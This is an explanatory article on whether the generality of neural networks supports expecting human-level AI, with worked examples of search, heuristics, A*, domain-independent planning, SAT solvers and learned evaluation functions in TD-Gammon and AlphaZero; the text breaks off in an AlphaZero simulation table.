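# Does the Generality of Neural Networks Justify Expecting Human-Level AI?

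## What is the argument from generality?

The argument from generality is a case for expecting neural networks, the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI), to reach human-level AI, which could do nearly all intellectual tasks about as well as people. Many older programs searched through possible solutions. Search can be applied to almost any problem that someone can state precisely, but people often had to supply specialist knowledge to make it work well. Neural networks learn much of that knowledge from data, and engineers train them in much the same way on photographs, board games and English prose. Some researchers therefore expect neural networks to succeed where the older programs stalled.

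Sceptics answer that many procedures are general. A statistician can fit a straight line to almost any table of numbers, but nobody concludes from this that line-fitting will lead to human-level AI. How strongly a program's generality supports that expectation depends on what the program does.

### Search, heuristics and neural networks

Search means finding a solution by generating and examining possible sequences of steps. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) gives the example of finding a route on a map. A program tries every turn from the starting point, then every sequence of two turns, then every sequence of three, until one ends at the destination. It needs no knowledge of the town beyond the map, but it is slow, because with three choices at each junction there are 59,049 sequences of ten turns.

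Planning is the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a described starting state to a goal. When changing a flat tyre, for example, the flat starts on the axle and the spare in the boot, and the goal is to have the spare on the axle. Each action has conditions (nobody can pull off a wheel while its nuts are tight) and effects. A planning program works out the order of actions from those descriptions alone, and the same program will plan deliveries if someone describes a warehouse to it instead. Bennett goes further, saying that any problem can in theory be expressed as a search.

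A heuristic is a rule or function that estimates which options are promising, so that a search can skip the rest. The route finder can use the straight-line distance from the end of a partial route to the destination, and put off exploring any route that leads the driver away. Someone who knew how roads and distances relate built this heuristic by hand, and it doesn't help with the tyre.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To predict a driver's journey time, for example, a network takes in the distance, the hour and the rainfall, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple curve or threshold to the sum. It repeats this through several layers until it produces one number, the predicted minutes. The prediction is nonsense when the weights are random, but becomes useful once the network has been trained on recorded journeys.

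The usual training procedure is gradient descent. A person in a shower with separate hot and cold taps does something similar, turning each tap slightly in whichever direction brings the water closer to comfortable, and then doing it again. For a network, the computer works out how the error would change if each weight rose a little, and moves the weight a small distance the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × (rate at which the error grows with the weight)

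Suppose a model predicts journey times using a single weight, 2 minutes per kilometre. It predicts 20 minutes for a 10-kilometre journey that took 30, so the squared error is 100 and changes at a rate of 2 × (20 − 30) × 10 = −200 per unit of weight. With a step size of 0.001, the weight rises to 2.2, which raises the prediction to 22 minutes and reduces the squared error to 64. Training repeats this adjustment over many journeys, and in a large network it adjusts billions of weights at once.

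The trained network can now replace straight-line distance in the route finder as a learned heuristic. The arithmetic that produced it doesn't refer to roads. Given chess positions and the results of games, the same arithmetic produces an estimate of who is winning. Bennett describes AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, as a hybrid of this kind, in which search explored sequences of legal moves and neural networks estimated how likely those sequences were to win.

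### The argument in five steps

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Search and planning programs can attack almost any well-defined problem, but the possibilities multiply so fast that the programs need heuristics.
2. People often had to write those heuristics themselves, one domain at a time.
3. Neural networks learn such guidance from data, by much the same recipe in every domain.
4. So the human effort that each new domain costs stops being the limit on what AI can do.
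5. So continued progress along this path should reach human level.

The first three steps describe how programs work and how people have built them. Step 4 is an inference, and even if it is sound, it removes only one obstacle. Progress may then be limited by data, computing power or something nobody has yet identified. Step 5 assumes that those limits will be overcome too. Bennett points out this assumption when discussing *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. Bennett reads the essay as saying that generally applicable tools can learn any behaviour if people add enough computing power, memory and data. Researchers use the term scaling for improving a system by adding such resources while keeping the method much the same. Bennett grants that scaling will eventually work, but remarks that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence".

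The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah comes close to stating the whole argument in the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021), a podcast interview from his time at the AI company DeepMind. He distinguishes learning systems from planning systems. A learning system receives examples of how it should behave and changes itself to do more of the same. A planning system takes a formal objective and searches over hypothetical sequences of actions that might achieve it. Shah draws this distinction to explain which safety problems affect which systems, but he later adds that he is much more convinced of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a common name for human-level AI) arriving through neural networks than through planning agents. In his best story for how AGI could arrive soon, people train larger networks on larger and more varied datasets,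 and the networks learn increasingly general heuristics until these are as good as human cognition.

Shah openly bases the argument on the premise that human cognition is "basically a bag of general heuristics". If people also do something that no collection of heuristics can match, then AI with better heuristics might still level off short of human ability.

Shah had considered a similar idea two years earlier. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), an interview by a group that researches the future of AI, he imagines a training process that looks for a program to play noughts and crosses. At first it finds rules of thumb, such as taking the centre if it is free, completing a line of two, and blocking the opponent's line of two. Eventually it comes across minimax, a search procedure that plays out every possible continuation to the end and picks the move with the best result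 against the opponent's strongest replies. Shah suggested that for many tasks gradient descent would do best by finding weights that carry out some such procedure, and he thought that human-level AI built with current techniques would probably work this way, with a jumble of heuristics inside it. If so, networks learn the search as well as the heuristics, and the opposition between learning and search in steps 1 and 3 is much less sharp.

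Parts of the argument also appear in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, a 2020 podcast with Shah and Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Shah recalls that image classifiers used to depend on SIFT and HOG, two hand-engineered methods for summarising local patterns in an image. Researchers then dropped both, trained neural networks directly on the images, and got far better results. He compares this with teaching a child to catch a ball, which works by playing catch rather than by explaining Newton's equations. He is discussing how AI might learn what people want, and he offers these examples as evidence that people are bad at writing down good representations in advance.

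Shlegeris comes closer to step 5. He attributes much of the recent progress to fairly unremarkable ideas applied with more computing power and data, and says he would be surprised if that progress did not continue to "transformative" AI. This means AI with at least the impact of the industrial revolution, which is a lower bar than human level. Shlegeris thinks AI no smarter than an octopus might meet it. Neither man cites the generality of neural networks in that conversation as a reason to expect human-level AI, and neither mentions older statistical methods.

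### The reply from statistics

Linear regression predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of other quantities. The nearest-neighbour method predicts the outcome of a new case from the most similar cases on record. Both learn from data, and people have applied them to crops, house prices and exam results for decades with hardly any change to the methods. Step 3 therefore seems to hold for them too. But then the same argument would imply that regression should reach human level, which nobody believes, so the argument for neural networks must depend on something other than generality.

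This objection is logically right, but neural networks may still reach human level for some other reason. The history of neural networks supports it. Shlegeris notes in the 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast that researchers proposed convolutional networks, a design suited to images, about 20 years before such networks did well on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The design was equally general throughout those 20 years, so no one could have predicted from its generality alone when it would start to do well.

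A defender can still say that the comparison with regression is unfair, citing Shah's example of image recognition. The classifiers that researchers trained on SIFT and HOG features were already general learning methods, but specialists had to design the features for pictures and would have had to design new ones for speech. So step 2 still holds in this case even though the learning method was general, and neural networks removed much of the need for hand-built features. One case from computer vision cannot settle how far the same is true of kernel methods, decision trees and other statistical methods.

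The economist Robin Hanson doubts the argument on other grounds. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he describes the hope that people need only switch on "some general machine learning algorithm" and let it find the right system. He thinks this is wrong about what intelligence is made of. In industry, education and the skills people learn at work, most of the value lies in many specific tools and rather little in the most general ones, and he expects minds to be similar. He gives the example of a program of 100,000 lines in which 100 lines take up 90% of the running time. If a brain were built like that, those 100 lines would fill most of its volume, but a scientist who understood them perfectly would still be missing nearly everything that makes the brain work.

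Hanson also cites a precedent. In the 1960s, he says, people did not appreciate how wide the range of tasks was, so they reasoned that a machine able to play chess must be clever enough to do anything. His argument does not depend on regression, and would hold even if neural networks were the only general learning method ever found.

### Four senses of "general"

People on both sides use "general" to mean at least four different things, and the argument is much stronger under some of these meanings than others.

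The weakest is the ability to *represent any function*. A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as anyone likes, but so can a polynomial with enough terms. For a network, this means that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't establish whether training will ever find them or how much data that would take. If Bennett is right that any problem can take the form of a search, then search has a comparable guarantee, and people still had to write heuristics for it.

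A method may instead be *applicable to any data*, so that engineers can run it on a new problem without inventing a new procedure. This is the property that step 3 describes most directly. It saves labour, but a method that has it can still perform poorly on every problem, and regression has it too. The reply from statistics succeeds completely against an argument that relies on this property.

"General" could instead mean *improving in every domain where people try it*. This is a claim about results, so regression no longer qualifies automatically. If neural networks had overtaken hand-built methods in vision, then speech, then games and translation, each success would be some evidence about the next domain. How much evidence depends on how people chose the domains. They tend to try neural networks where examples are plentiful, and Bennett observes that far more problems have little data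 than have a lot.

All three of these are properties of a method. A system can also be general, meaning that *one finished program does many kinds of task*. This sense is the closest to the argument's conclusion, because human-level AI would be a general system. A regression fitted to house prices predicts only house prices. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2020, the year after Hanson's interview, wrote essays, computer code and, as Bennett notes, love letters. Shah's 2019 account relies on this kind of generality. He told AI Impacts that learning systems struggle badly with situations unlike their training, and that training one system on a huge variety of tasks mostly avoids this problem, because few situations are then unlike its training.

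Even so, breadth is different from level of skill, since a program can do a thousand things badly. The standard a system must meet also depends on how AGI is defined. Bennett reserves the term for a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist and can plan and run useful experiments. Having mastered a long list of tasks would not be enough to meet that definition.

Once the senses of generality are distinguished, Shah and Hanson agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Shah says he is much closer to Hanson's view that intelligence is a collection of heuristics than to the view that it has a neat formal core. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, Shah replies to Hanson that people can learn so many tasks so quickly because of a few underlying factors, such as the ability to absorb culture. He argues that nearly every task requires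 these factors at close to human level, so an AI that reached that level would overtake people on many tasks at about the same time.

Hanson and Shah disagree about where the many small tools come from. Hanson thinks that evolution found them over a very long time, and that no easy learning algorithm will find them outside the environment that shaped them. Shah suspects that babies learn almost everything from experience, which would mean that a general learner with enough experience could do the same. He told AI Impacts that if evolution had built a lot into the human brain, he would expect human-level AI to take longer.

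## Why does search need heuristics, and must people write them?

Search needs heuristics because the number of possible sequences of steps grows exponentially with their length. In the best-known early programs, people supplied the heuristics one domain at a time, consistent with step 2 of the argument from generality. By about 2000, however, planning programs were deriving useful heuristics from the problem statement alone, though people still had to write that statement.

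### How fast the possibilities multiply

A blind search has no estimate of which options are promising. Its cost depends mainly on two numbers. The branching factor, b, is the average number of options at each step, and the depth, d, is the number of steps in the shortest solution. There is one starting position, there are b positions one step away, and each of those opens b more. To be sure of finding a solution d steps away, the program may have to generate

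1 + b + b² + … + b^d

positions, which programmers call nodes. With ten options at each step and a solution six steps away, that makes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 nodes. A seventh step takes the total past 11 million. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion, and faster hardware does little against it, since a computer ten times as fast reaches only one step further.

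No ordering of the nodes avoids this. Korf (1985), in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*, considers programs that use only the starting position, the available actions and a test for recognising a solution. Suppose such a program is meant to find any solution at depth d, but skips one of the b^d positions there. If the only solution were in that position, the program would miss it. To do better, a program must use more information about the problem.

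A heuristic is one kind of further information. If it lets the program ignore seven of the ten options at every step without losing the solution, the effective branching factor falls to 3. The total then falls to 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,093 nodes, about a thousandth as many as before.

If the goal is a single known position and every action is reversible, a program can also search forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. Each covers only half the distance, so the number of positions searched grows roughly with b^(d/2), where b is the branching factor and d is the length of the solution. Korf used this method on Rubik's Cube, where the effective branching factor is 13.5, and found solutions up to 11 moves long. But a typical scrambled cube needs about 18 moves, so halving the exponent wasn't enough to solve it.

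### How A* uses an estimate

Ignoring options outright is risky, because the solution may lie behind one of them. The A* algorithm (pronounced "A star") keeps them all and uses the heuristic to decide which to examine first. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced it with the example of finding the shortest road route between two cities. For every position n that it has reached, A* calculates

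f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the lowest-cost route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is the heuristic's estimate of the cost from n to the goal. Their sum, f(n), estimates the cost of a whole route through n. A* repeatedly picks the position with the smallest f and generates the positions one step beyond it. It stops when it picks the goal.

Suppose a driver can leave home through Ashby, 4 km away, or Barton, 6 km away. In a straight line, the destination is 6 km from Ashby and 5 km from Barton, so f is 4 + 6 = 10 for Ashby and 6 + 5 = 11 for Barton. A* checks Ashby first and finds a winding 9 km road to the destination, which makes a route of 13 km. Barton's f is less than 13, so A* checks Barton too, finds a direct 5 km road, and returns the 11 km route.

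The estimates must be admissible, meaning they never exceed the true remaining distance. Straight-line distance is admissible because no road can be shorter. If the program had wrongly estimated that Barton was 9 km from the destination, Barton's f would have been 15, and A* would have returned the longer, 13 km route.

Admissible estimates guarantee that A* returns a shortest route. To see why, suppose A* is about to return a route that is longer than the best one. Then A* has reached some position on the best route by the shortest path but has not yet examined it. That position's g is exact and its h is not too high, so its f is at most the length of the best route. This is less than the f of the route A* is about to return, so A* would have picked the position first. The proof also assumes that every step has at least some fixed positive length, which rules out endless paths of ever shorter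 steps.

An estimate of zero everywhere is also admissible. The guarantee still holds, but A* spreads out from the start in all directions, regardless of where the goal is. So A* works on any problem of this form, but its speed depends on h. Hart and colleagues expected h to come from knowledge of the domain. They cite a geometry program that used diagrams to direct its search for proofs, and game programs that relied on peculiarities of particular games.

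### What a better estimate saves

Sliding-tile puzzles are a standard way to measure this. The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a 3 × 3 frame, and the player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. One heuristic counts the tiles that are out of place. Another, the Manhattan distance, adds up how many squares each tile is from its proper place, counting along rows and columns. Both are admissible, since a move shifts one tile by one square. Course slides from the University of Washington show a position in which all eight tiles are out of place, at distances of 3, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 2. The first heuristic gives 8 and the Manhattan distance gives 18, a much more useful lower limit on the number of moves needed.

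*Solving Problems by Searching*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, reports the average number of nodes each method generated over 100 random puzzles for each solution length. MIT's *6.034 Artificial Intelligence* course slides (2004) add a count for blind search with 14-move solutions and an estimate for 24-move solutions.

| Moves in shortest solution | Blind search | A* with misplaced tiles | A* with Manhattan distance |
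|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 112 | 13 | 12 |
| 8 | 6,384 | 39 | 25 |
| 14 | 3,473,941 | 539 | 113 |
| 24 | about 54 billion | 39,135 | 1,641 |

The textbook also gives 3,644,035 nodes for blind search at 12 moves, and concludes that Manhattan distance makes the search 50,000 times as efficient. That node count is almost certainly ten times too high. It exceeds MIT's figure for the harder 14-move puzzles, and it doesn't fit the textbook's own count of about 47,000 at ten moves. The number of nodes in blind search on this puzzle grows about 2.8-fold with each move, which would give roughly 370,000 at 12. Someone may have lost the decimal point from an average of 364,403.5. Manhattan distance would then make the search about 5,000 times as efficient.

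The blind-search figures also make the 8-puzzle look harder than it is. It has only 181,440 reachable arrangements (half of 9 factorial), so nearly all of the 54 billion nodes are repeat visits. A program could avoid most of them by storing the arrangements it had already visited. This is impractical for the 15-puzzle, the 4 × 4 version, which has about 10 trillion arrangements. When Korf ran A* with Manhattan distance on 100 random 15-puzzles in 1985, it ran out of memory after storing about 30,000 nodes each time and solved none of them. He also tried a variant called IDA*, which stores only its current path and starts again with a higher limit on f whenever it fails. IDA* solved all 100, typically in about half an hour of computing time. Both algorithms used the same heuristic, so the gain came entirely from a better general algorithm.

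With the algorithm fixed, better heuristics brought even larger gains. *Additive Pattern Database Heuristics* (Felner, Korf and Hanan, 2011) compared several on 1,000 random 15-puzzles whose shortest solutions averaged 52.6 moves. With Manhattan distance, IDA* generated an average of 401,189,630 nodes per puzzle. When two tiles are in the right row but in the wrong order, one must leave the row to let the other pass, so the heuristic can safely add two moves to its estimate. This change cut the average to 40,224,625 nodes. The best heuristic used large tables of exact move counts for one group of seven tiles and another of eight, and cut the average to 36,710 nodes. Raising the average initial estimate from 36.9 moves with Manhattan distance to 45.6 with these tables made the search about 11,000 times smaller.

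These results also qualify the earlier example, in which a heuristic cut the branching factor from 10 to 3. Felner and colleagues cite a theory of IDA* in which the number of nodes grows with depth at the full branching factor, whatever the heuristic. A better heuristic acts more like shortening the problem by a fixed number of steps. On a six-step problem with ten options at each step, removing three steps leaves 1,111 nodes, close to the 1,093 in the earlier example. On a 12-step problem, removing three steps leaves more than a billion nodes, whereas a branching factor of 3 would give 797,161.

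If the theory is right, a good heuristic delays the combinatorial explosion but doesn't prevent it. Results on larger puzzles suggest the same. Searches with the same type of table took between 2 billion and 1.8 trillion nodes on ten random 5 × 5 puzzles, and the three researchers knew of no method that could solve random 6 × 6 puzzles.

### Search against an opponent

Chess programs use minimax, as in Shah's noughts-and-crosses example. Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move as a full minimax search with less work. Suppose the program has established that one move leads to at least an even position. It then considers another move and finds that the opponent could reply by winning the program's queen. It can reject that move without checking the other replies, because the opponent already has one that makes it worse than the first move.

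How much work this saves depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) explains that, with b legal moves per position and a search d moves deep, the number of final positions examined ranges from b^d when the order is bad to about b^(d/2) when it is perfect. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position, so looking four moves ahead (two by each side) means examining 1,500,625 final positions in the worst case and 2,449 in the best. A rule for ordering moves is therefore also a heuristic, although a bad ordering rule only slows the search and never changes the answer.

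Plaat and colleagues measured how well three tournament programs, for chess, draughts and Othello, ordered their moves. When a program could skip the remaining moves at a position, the first move it tried was usually enough to justify skipping them. At positions it had searched deeply, this was true more than 90% of the time. Much of the ordering came from the program's own earlier, shallower searches. At the edge of the search, where no earlier results existed, the chess and draughts programs used the "history heuristic", which ranks moves by how well they have worked elsewhere in the same search, so no chess player had to write down which moves to try first. The Othello program relied on fixed knowledge of the game there and ordered its moves less well, though the three games differ too much for a fair comparison.

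Even with perfect move ordering, the search grows exponentially, so no chess program can search from the opening to checkmate. The program has to stop somewhere and estimate who is winning. Programmers call the function that makes this estimate an evaluation function, and people put most of their chess knowledge into it.

### General in name

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver in 1957. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something blocked that action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. With the flat tyre, mounting the spare would remove the difference, but the flat is in the way, so removing the flat becomes the new goal.

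The General Problem Solver used the same procedure for logic exercises and for puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. But for each domain, people also had to supply hand-built heuristics: a table of which actions reduce which differences between the current state and the goal, and a ranking of those differences by difficulty. The program solved small, tidy problems but, despite its name, never became a general reasoner.

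In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and named the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. Methods that worked on toy problems failed as the problems grew. When a program did limit the explosion, Lighthill gave much of the credit to human knowledge its programmers had built in. His report contributed to severe cuts in British funding for AI. AI researchers disputed much of the report at the time, but he was right that results on small problems were a poor guide to large ones.

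Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the most famous example of step 2. It ran alpha-beta search on custom chips. Its evaluation function scored features such as the king's safety and the arrangement of the pawns, and its designers chose and adjusted most of these by hand, with help from grandmasters. Nobody could have used that function for another game. Rich Sutton draws a different lesson from Deep Blue, about computing power.

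The rest of the design would not have worked for every game either. John McCarthy, one of the inventors of alpha-beta pruning, remarked that chess programs depend on the limited branching of chess and that the same ideas are inadequate for Go (quoted on ChessProgramming.org's page *Alpha Beta*). A Go player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn. People never managed to write a good evaluation function for Go, so AlphaGo's neural networks had to learn one.

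### Heuristics from the statement of the problem

The record so far supports step 2. But Russell and Norvig raise a possible problem for it in *Solving Problems by Searching* when they ask whether a computer could have invented Manhattan distance mechanically.

A program could find heuristics itself by making the puzzle easier. The rules allow a tile to move to a square if the square is next to it and empty. If the program removes "and empty", tiles can slide over one another directly to their goal squares, and the fewest moves needed to solve this relaxed puzzle is the Manhattan distance. If the program also removes "next to it", each misplaced tile can reach its goal in one move, so the estimate is the number of misplaced tiles. Both estimates are admissible because any solution to the real puzzle also obeys the relaxed rules, so the shortest relaxed solution can't be longer than the shortest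 real one.

Domain-independent planners apply this idea to any problem in their input language. That language describes each action by the facts it needs, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. Here is a simple version of the flat tyre:

| Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen nuts | nuts tight | nuts loose | nuts tight |
| Remove flat | nuts loose, flat on axle | axle free, flat on ground | flat on axle |
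| Fetch spare | spare in boot | spare on ground | spare in boot |
| Mount spare | nuts loose, axle free, spare on ground | spare on axle | axle free, spare on ground |
| Tighten nuts | nuts loose | nuts tight | nuts loose |
| Stow flat | flat on ground | flat in boot | flat on ground |

At the start the nuts are tight, the flat is on the axle and the spare is in the boot. The goal is to have the spare on the axle, the nuts tight and the flat in the boot. The shortest real plan uses all six actions.

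To get an estimate, the planner ignores the last column, so a fact that becomes true stays true. The nuts still count as tight after they are loosened, so the plan doesn't need to tighten them again. Five actions then reach the goal: loosen, remove, fetch, mount and stow. The heuristic h_FF, named after the Fast Forward planner, builds a relaxed plan like this one and counts its actions, so its estimate here is 5.

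A slightly older heuristic, h_add, adds up costs without finding a plan. A fact that is already true costs 0. Any other fact costs 1 for the action that adds it, plus the costs of everything that action needs. "Nuts loose" therefore costs 1, "axle free" and "flat on ground" cost 2 each, and "spare on ground" costs 1. "Spare on axle" costs 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5 and "flat in boot" costs 1 + 2 = 3. "Nuts tight" is already true, so the total is 8. The true cost is only 6, but h_add counts the loosening three times and the removal twice. The estimate isn't admissible, so a planner that uses it can't guarantee a shortest plan. Many planners do without that guarantee because they only need to find a reasonable plan quickly.

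The same code produces such estimates for any problem that someone describes in these three columns.

A planner can also roughly estimate the distance to the goal by counting the landmarks still to come. A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every plan, such as "nuts loose". A planner can discover that this is a landmark by removing the action that adds it and checking that the goal becomes unreachable, even with deletions ignored. LAMA, a planner by Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal, combined landmarks with h_FF and won the 2008 international competition for planners that may return any valid plan. The problems came from many domains, and the planners had to run on them without manual adjustment.

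The tables that did so well on the 15-puzzle, called pattern databases, are partly hand-built and partly automatic. Felner and colleagues chose which tiles to group together. The program filled in the tables by searching backwards from the solved puzzle and recording, for each arrangement of a group's tiles, how many moves of those tiles were needed to return them to their solved positions. Because each move counts towards only one group, the program can add the groups' counts without overestimating the number of moves needed to solve the puzzle. A program using similar tables had earlier found the first optimal solutions to random Rubik's Cubes.

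Automatic heuristics are good on some problems and poor on others. For instance, ignoring deletions works badly when resources run out, because a lorry in the relaxed problem still has the fuel it has burned. In *Learning Search-Space Specific Heuristics Using Neural Networks*, Yu, Kuroiwa and Fukunaga (2023) treat h_FF and landmark counting as the established baselines, but they point out that any such heuristic's performance depends on the domain, and that designing one for many domains is hard. People who need the fastest possible solver for one domain therefore still have a reason to build in what they know about it. But search programs can also get useful heuristics without people building in such knowledge.

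### Solvers that learn from dead ends

SAT solvers guide their search with information they gather during it. The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some set of yes-or-no choices meets every condition on a list. Engineers translate questions about circuits, software and timetables into this form. Thirty choices allow more than a billion combinations, and practical problems have many more choices.

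Suppose a solver is drawing up a hospital rota. It puts Ann on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, works out what follows, fills in dozens of other shifts, and then finds that nobody can cover Wednesday night. A simple program would change the last shift it filled in. A modern solver traces the contradiction back to its causes. If Ann's and Ben's shifts were enough to produce it, the solver adds a condition that forbids that pair, however the other shifts are filled. It also raises the score of each choice involved in the conflict and lets old scores fade. It next decides the choice with the highest score, so it focuses on choices involved in recent conflicts.

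People wrote the scoring rule once for every problem that can be stated in this form, and the scores come from the problem being solved. The history heuristic in chess programs works similarly. Solvers of this type still take exponential time on some problems. Obviously, 101 pigeons won't fit into 100 holes with one pigeon in each, but the proofs that standard solvers construct for such cases grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. The solvers succeed in industry because industrial problems tend to have structure that they can exploit by adding a few well-chosen conditions.

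### The description of the problem

Every program so far depended on somebody to state the problem exactly. Chrestien, Komenda and colleagues (2022), in *A Differentiable Loss Function for Learning Heuristics in A\**, note that a planner works in "a model of the environment provided by the user". The rules of chess are such a model, and they fit on a page. Nobody has written a model for most everyday tasks, and it is easy to make mistakes when writing one. The description of the flat tyre above leaves out the jack. No heuristic derived from that description could reveal the omission, and a planner would return a six-step plan that no driver could carry out.

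Domain-independent planners go a long way towards supplying heuristics without any training data. But they can't use a photograph until someone has turned it into facts and actions, so neural networks could help with more than heuristics.

*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) calls this a knowledge-acquisition bottleneck and presents Latplan, a system built to remove it. Latplan receives pairs of unlabeled images, each pair showing a scene before and after one permitted action. In the 15-puzzle example, it isn't told that the images show tiles or that tiles slide. One neural network learns to compress each image into a string of true-or-false facts from which it can redraw the image. The 15-puzzle example uses 200 of these facts, with names like z0 and z199, and no person chose their meanings. Other networks sort the changes between images into a few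 hundred actions and learn which facts each action requires, makes true and makes false.

The result is a description in the standard planning language. A user then supplies pictures of the starting position and the goal. Latplan translates both into facts and passes the problem to Fast Downward, an ordinary planner that was not designed for images. With LM-cut, an admissible heuristic based on landmarks, Fast Downward found an optimal 14-step plan for a 15-puzzle made from a scrambled picture, and Latplan displayed the plan as a series of images. Asai and colleagues also tested the system on picture versions of five other puzzles, including the 8-puzzle and the box-pushing game Sokoban.

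Here the neural networks learned the description, and the heuristic came from older, general-purpose code. Asai and colleagues count this as an advantage over systems such as AlphaZero, a game-playing program that must generate huge amounts of data to learn an evaluation function for each new game. Once a problem is in symbolic form, a classical planner can estimate distances to the goal even in a new domain, so in this respect its heuristic is more general than the learned one.

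Latplan has worked only in small worlds. It is designed for settings where each action always has the same result and the images show everything relevant. Its training examples must be drawn evenly from all the situations that can arise, which is hard to do outside a simulator, and a single picture must specify the goal completely. Its facts describe whole scenes, with no general representation of an object, so Latplan must be retrained if someone adds a new object.

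## How does a neural network learn a heuristic, and how much search does it save?

A neural network learns a heuristic by adjusting its weights until its estimates match more accurate ones, which can come from solved problems, finished games or a search. With a learned heuristic, a chess program has beaten the best conventional program while examining about 900 times fewer positions. The saving in computing power is smaller, because a large network takes much longer to evaluate a position than a hand-built formula, and training also uses a lot of search.

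Solved problems are the simplest source of training data for a heuristic. *Heuristic Search Planning with Deep Neural Networks* (Chrestien, Pevný and colleagues, 2021) trains a network on puzzles that an ordinary planner has already solved. If the shortest plan has 20 actions, the starting position is 20 actions from the goal, the next position is 19 away, and so on, so one plan provides 20 examples. The trained network then estimates the distance for new positions, and A\* uses that estimate as h. Nobody can supply such exact answers for most chess positions, so game programs have to learn from approximate ones.

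### Samuel's draughts program and TD-Gammon

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, spent much of the 1950s on a program that learned to play draughts (checkers). It scored a position with a weighted sum of features, such as control of the centre. To improve the weights, the program scored a position directly, then searched a few moves ahead and scored the positions it found. The score from the search is usually more accurate, because the search finds captures that the formula misses. The program therefore changed the weights to bring the direct score closer to the score from the search.

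In 1962 the program won a well-publicised game against Robert Nealey, a strong American player, though it never reached the level of the champions. It also couldn't invent features, and could only pick 16 at a time from a list of 38 that Samuel had written.

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, used a neural network to judge backgammon positions. The network learned by comparing its own successive estimates. Suppose it gives White a 50% chance of winning, and a 60% chance one move later. The later estimate is usually better because it is closer to the end of the game, so training raises the earlier one slightly towards 60%. After the last move, the actual result replaces the estimate. Over many games, information about the results spreads back to earlier positions.

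TD-Gammon started with random weights and learned by playing against itself. A version that received only the raw board position matched Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert moves using hand-built features. Tesauro then added hand-built features and a shallow search to TD-Gammon. After 1.5 million training games, the resulting version lost a 40-game series to Bill Robertie, one of the world's best players, by one point.

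The same kind of learning did much worse in chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) list several attempts in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. NeuroChess, from the mid-1990s, had 175 hand-built input features and still won only 13% of its games against GnuChess, a free conventional program. Giraffe reached international master standard in 2015, but conventional programs had been far stronger for years. Networks couldn't compete because the conventional programs' hand-built evaluations were so much faster. Backgammon may also have been an unusually easy case, since the dice force a program to explore a wide range of positions. TD-Gammon's method was as general in 1992 as it was 25 years later, but for most of that time its success in backgammon was a poor guide to how well it would work in other games.

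### How AlphaZero guides its search

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, had two kinds of network. A policy network estimated how likely a strong player was to choose each legal move, and a value network estimated who would win. The policy network first learned from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero then played better without learning from any human games. In late 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same design to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

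AlphaZero has a single network with a policy output and a value output. The policy output narrows the search. Looking four moves ahead in chess means considering about 1.5 million sequences, but if the policy output puts nearly all its probability on three moves at each turn, the search spends most of its time on 81 sequences. The value output rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the program doesn't have to play each sequence to the end of the game. Earlier Go programs evaluated a position by finishing the game many times with quick, partly random moves.

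To choose a move, AlphaZero runs many simulations, each with three steps:

1. Start at the current position and keep following the move with the highest score, until reaching a position that the search has not yet evaluated.
2. Run the network on that position to get its value and the probabilities of its moves.
3. Add the value to the running average of every move on the path, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves.

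Silver and colleagues describe the score in words. The formula, which AlphaGo Zero also used, is

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is a position and a is one of its legal moves. Q(s,a) is the average value of the simulations that have tried the move. P(s,a) is the move's prior, the probability that the policy output gives it. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the position, including the visit on which the network first evaluated it, and N(s,a) is the number of times it has tried the move. The constant c sets the weight of the second part of the formula.

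Suppose moves A, B and C have priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, c is 1, and an untried move has a Q of 0. Six simulations might go as follows.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.14 | A | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.17 | B | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 | B | +0.2 |
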